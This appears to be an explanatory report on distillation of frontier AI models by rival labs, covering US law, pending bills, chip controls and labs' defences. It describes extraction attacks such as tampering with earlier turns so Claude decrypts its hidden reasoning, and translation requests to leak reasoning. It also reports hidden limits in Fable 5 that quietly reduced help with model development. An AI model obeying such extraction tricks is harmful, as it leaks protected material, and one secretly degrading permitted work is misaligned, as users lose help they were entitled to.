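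The lack of copyright may also weaken the contract. A lab would rely on ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), in which an appeals court enforced a licence restricting the use of telephone listings that copyright did not protect. An accused copier would rely on X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), in which a federal judge in California dismissed claims over the copying of public posts, partly because X was trying to create its own private copyright system.

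Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it may not cover answers that a lab sells to millions of people. A lab might still have a claim over reasoning that it hides, or over answers that a rival collects in bulk. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), an appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be unlawful, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The lab would also have to connect its answers to the rival's product, which is hard to prove, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the American debate.

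The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing computers without permission. The Supreme Court ruled in Van Buren (2021) that someone with permission to access information does not break that law merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose. A lab therefore probably has a better case under this law against someone who returns under a false name after a ban than against a paying customer who trains a model on the answers.

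In any of these cases, the developer's staff and money may be in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Suing the American cloud companies that host the copied model would be easier, but they have no contract with the lab about its answers. A trade-secret claim against them might succeed if the lab could show that they knew how the developer had obtained its data. The White House concluded in a memorandum that existing hacking and trade-secret laws are inadequate against large-scale extraction, according to 商傳媒's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

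### Washington's measures and Beijing's warning

Several bills are before Congress (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026; CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has tightened its controls on chips.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Sanctions and export controls against foreign copiers, and a public list of them | Through a House committee; not law by mid-November |
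| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary guidance on preventing distillation, written by the standards agency NIST | New in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | No Chinese models, or software built on them, in federal agencies | New in October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | A similar ban for the Defense Department, which also covers models distilled from Chinese ones | Still a proposal in October |
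| Commerce Department chip rule | Licences to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November |

Huxiu reported in July that the full House had passed the first of these bills, but 商傳媒's later report mentions only the committee. Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

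The two bans on government use would reduce what a copy is worth, but they would not stop anyone from copying. An American software company that builds on Kimi could no longer sell that product to federal agencies, and some companies would probably choose an American model for all their customers to avoid maintaining two versions.

The government could also use the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House considered listing DeepSeek for its alleged military ties, but held back in June to avoid a quarrel before President Trump met Xi Jinping. Zhou reports that the government had listed no company for distillation by mid-October, and that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested the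 labs' own defences might make immediate intervention less necessary.

A lab on the list can still build good models. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, and released GLM-5.2 well over a year later.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in July, as AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reported. The ministry repeated the threat on 9 September, the day after the American advisory on distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a promise of "resolute countermeasures" but gives no details. Restricting overseas access to Chinese models would be a poor way to retaliate, because it would remove the frontier labs' cheapest competitors.

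### Making a model harder to copy

Anthropic has published the most detail about its technical defences. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's October announcement. Account checks have limits, because attackers use resold accounts as well as fake ones. They can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to stop than direct attacks.

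Another defence protects the model's reasoning. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to API customers, whose software sends it back with each new request so that Claude can continue from it. Until recently, a user could change the earlier part of the conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic's newest models now return an error if anything before the encrypted reasoning has changed. This check applies to every API account using Fable 5.2. For several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse in new accounts.

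Some honest developers have to rewrite their software as a result. Many programs shorten long conversations by summarising the early parts, or add tools halfway through a job, and both can trigger the error. Developers can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. People who use Claude's own apps don't need to change anything.

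Anthropic's test suggests that the reasoning is worth protecting. A student trained on the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing public software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. In the earlier pricing example, where each point of success rate was worth $2.50 a task, that 8.6-point difference would let the closed lab charge $21.50 more per task. The advantage may not last, because in the experiments on smaller models, students trained on summaries caught up after reinforcement learning.

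Anthropic also uses software to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as requests to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests set off this filter. If the rate were 0.1%, with errors spread evenly, a coding agent that made 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, so honest customers sometimes pay for an answer they don't receive.

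A lab can also mark its answers. In one well-known method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, differently at each step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Unmarked text takes about 50% of its tokens from the favoured halves. If a student trained on marked text takes 51%, a sample of 100,000 of its tokens would contain about 1,000 more favoured tokens than unmarked text would, more than six times the typical random variation of 158. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed in 2024 that they could detect training on marked text even when it made up only 5% of the student's training text.

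Marking a model's output does little harm to honest customers, but it identifies a copier only after the copying. A copier can weaken the mark by having another model reword the text, and an innocent developer may train on marked text from the public web. In the remarks Fedasiuk quotes, Scott Bessent makes a claim about "watermarks" in Chinese models without explaining what sort of mark he means.

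Finally, a lab can restrict its strongest models. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, Sacra reports. This keeps some dangerous abilities away from rivals, who can still buy access to Fable. Fable 5 sent requests it classified as distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a LessWrong post.

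Fable 5 also had hidden limits that reduced its help with developing frontier models. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. The limits were not aimed at distillation, but they angered some users, who could not tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or deliberate. Anthropic made the limits visible within days.

### What the defences have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the actual drop may be smaller. The remaining data could still be useful to distillers. The campaigns Anthropic alleged in February and June involved somewhere between 450 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. A cut of 90% to 99% would have left 4.5 billion to 110 billion, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to teach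 R1's skills to its smaller models.

Blocking distillers also costs Anthropic sales. Wallstreetcn reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of their paid traffic. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, even five trillion tokens would bring in only $250 million. If the lost sales are roughly that large, copying accounts for only a small part of the 5% to 7% of revenue that came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules.

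Anthropic complains that a lab earns more by doing nothing to stop distillation, because distillers are paying customers. It has urged other labs and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, since copiers can otherwise move to whichever strong model is easiest to copy. Copiers that learned from GPT or Gemini would still compete with Claude.

Reuters has found signs that copying continues but that safeguards are hindering it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. A week later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten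 Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

### Free-riding or ordinary learning?

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman who sponsors the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that China is choosing to stay six to 12 months behind. He argued that by distilling American models, Chinese labs can keep up for 5% to 10% of the spending until the American market falters, and then overtake. The spending figure fits the experience of Z.ai and MiniMax, although copying explains only part of their savings. His claim that Chinese labs could then overtake is less convincing, because a lab that passes the models it copies has nothing better to copy and needs strong research of its own.

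Anthropic accepts distillation as a method, but objects on both safety and commercial grounds to rivals doing it without permission and releasing the results with weaker safeguards. It considers a copied model more dangerous if its developer publishes the weights, because no government can then control where its abilities spread. Harrigan's Democratic co-sponsor, George Whitesides, similarly argues that each month of delay gives developers time to build safeguards.

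Fedasiuk would punish the fraud without banning distillation. Anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, so a ban would be unenforceable, and it would also shield two or three frontier labs from smaller American developers. According to 商傳媒, critics of the model theft bill object that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that each lab can rewrite whenever it likes. They want Congress to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names.

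Sequoia Capital wants American companies to be able to distil American models legally. Thinking Machines could train on Kimi's answers because the licence allowed it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using GPT and Claude this way. Sequoia proposes that frontier labs sell training rights to approved companies, with audits, a delay behind the newest model, and limits on dangerous abilities. If the labs refused, the government could eventually make such access a condition of large federal contracts. Sequoia has invested in both Anthropic and smaller AI companies, so it has financial interests on both sides of this question.

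The cost of such a licence to the labs would depend on the delay. For the illustrative lab, a licence that brought a cheap rival forward by a month would have to earn more than $750 million to be worth selling. Licensing a model that open-weight developers had already matched would cost the lab almost nothing, though buyers would pay less for it.

The labs' critics also accuse them of a double standard. Authors, artists and news organisations are suing American labs for training on their work without permission, and China's commerce ministry points out that American companies distil Chinese models. The comparison with Thinking Machines fails because that company had permission. The comparison with the authors is harder to answer, since the labs trained on work without its owners' agreement and now want their own terms respected. The labs can still object that distillers used fake accounts,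 but that doesn't explain why a paying customer who gave a real name should be barred from training a model on the answers.

### How many months could protection add?

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The safeguards are only partly responsible for this delay of a month or two. The new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older and smaller model, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

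Access to chips could matter more than distillation. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each major release trails the frontier by three months at launch. With six months between releases, Moonshot's best model would be three to nine months behind, or six on average. With 12 months between releases, it would be three to 15 months behind, or nine on average. The added delay for customers would be less than three months, because Moonshot can improve a model between major releases, as it did with K3.1 Pro, and other developers can fill the gap.

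American open-weight models also limit how much the labs could gain. Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in early December. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models, the frontier labs' lead over the best open-weight alternative would grow by about three months, or somewhat more if American developers that learn from Chinese models also slowed down.

The labs' own defences will therefore probably add about a month to their lead, and perhaps two if every frontier lab adopts them. Strict chip controls could bring the total to around three months. Even one month could turn the illustrative lab's loss into a small profit, but none of these measures would protect Anthropic from competition from OpenAI.
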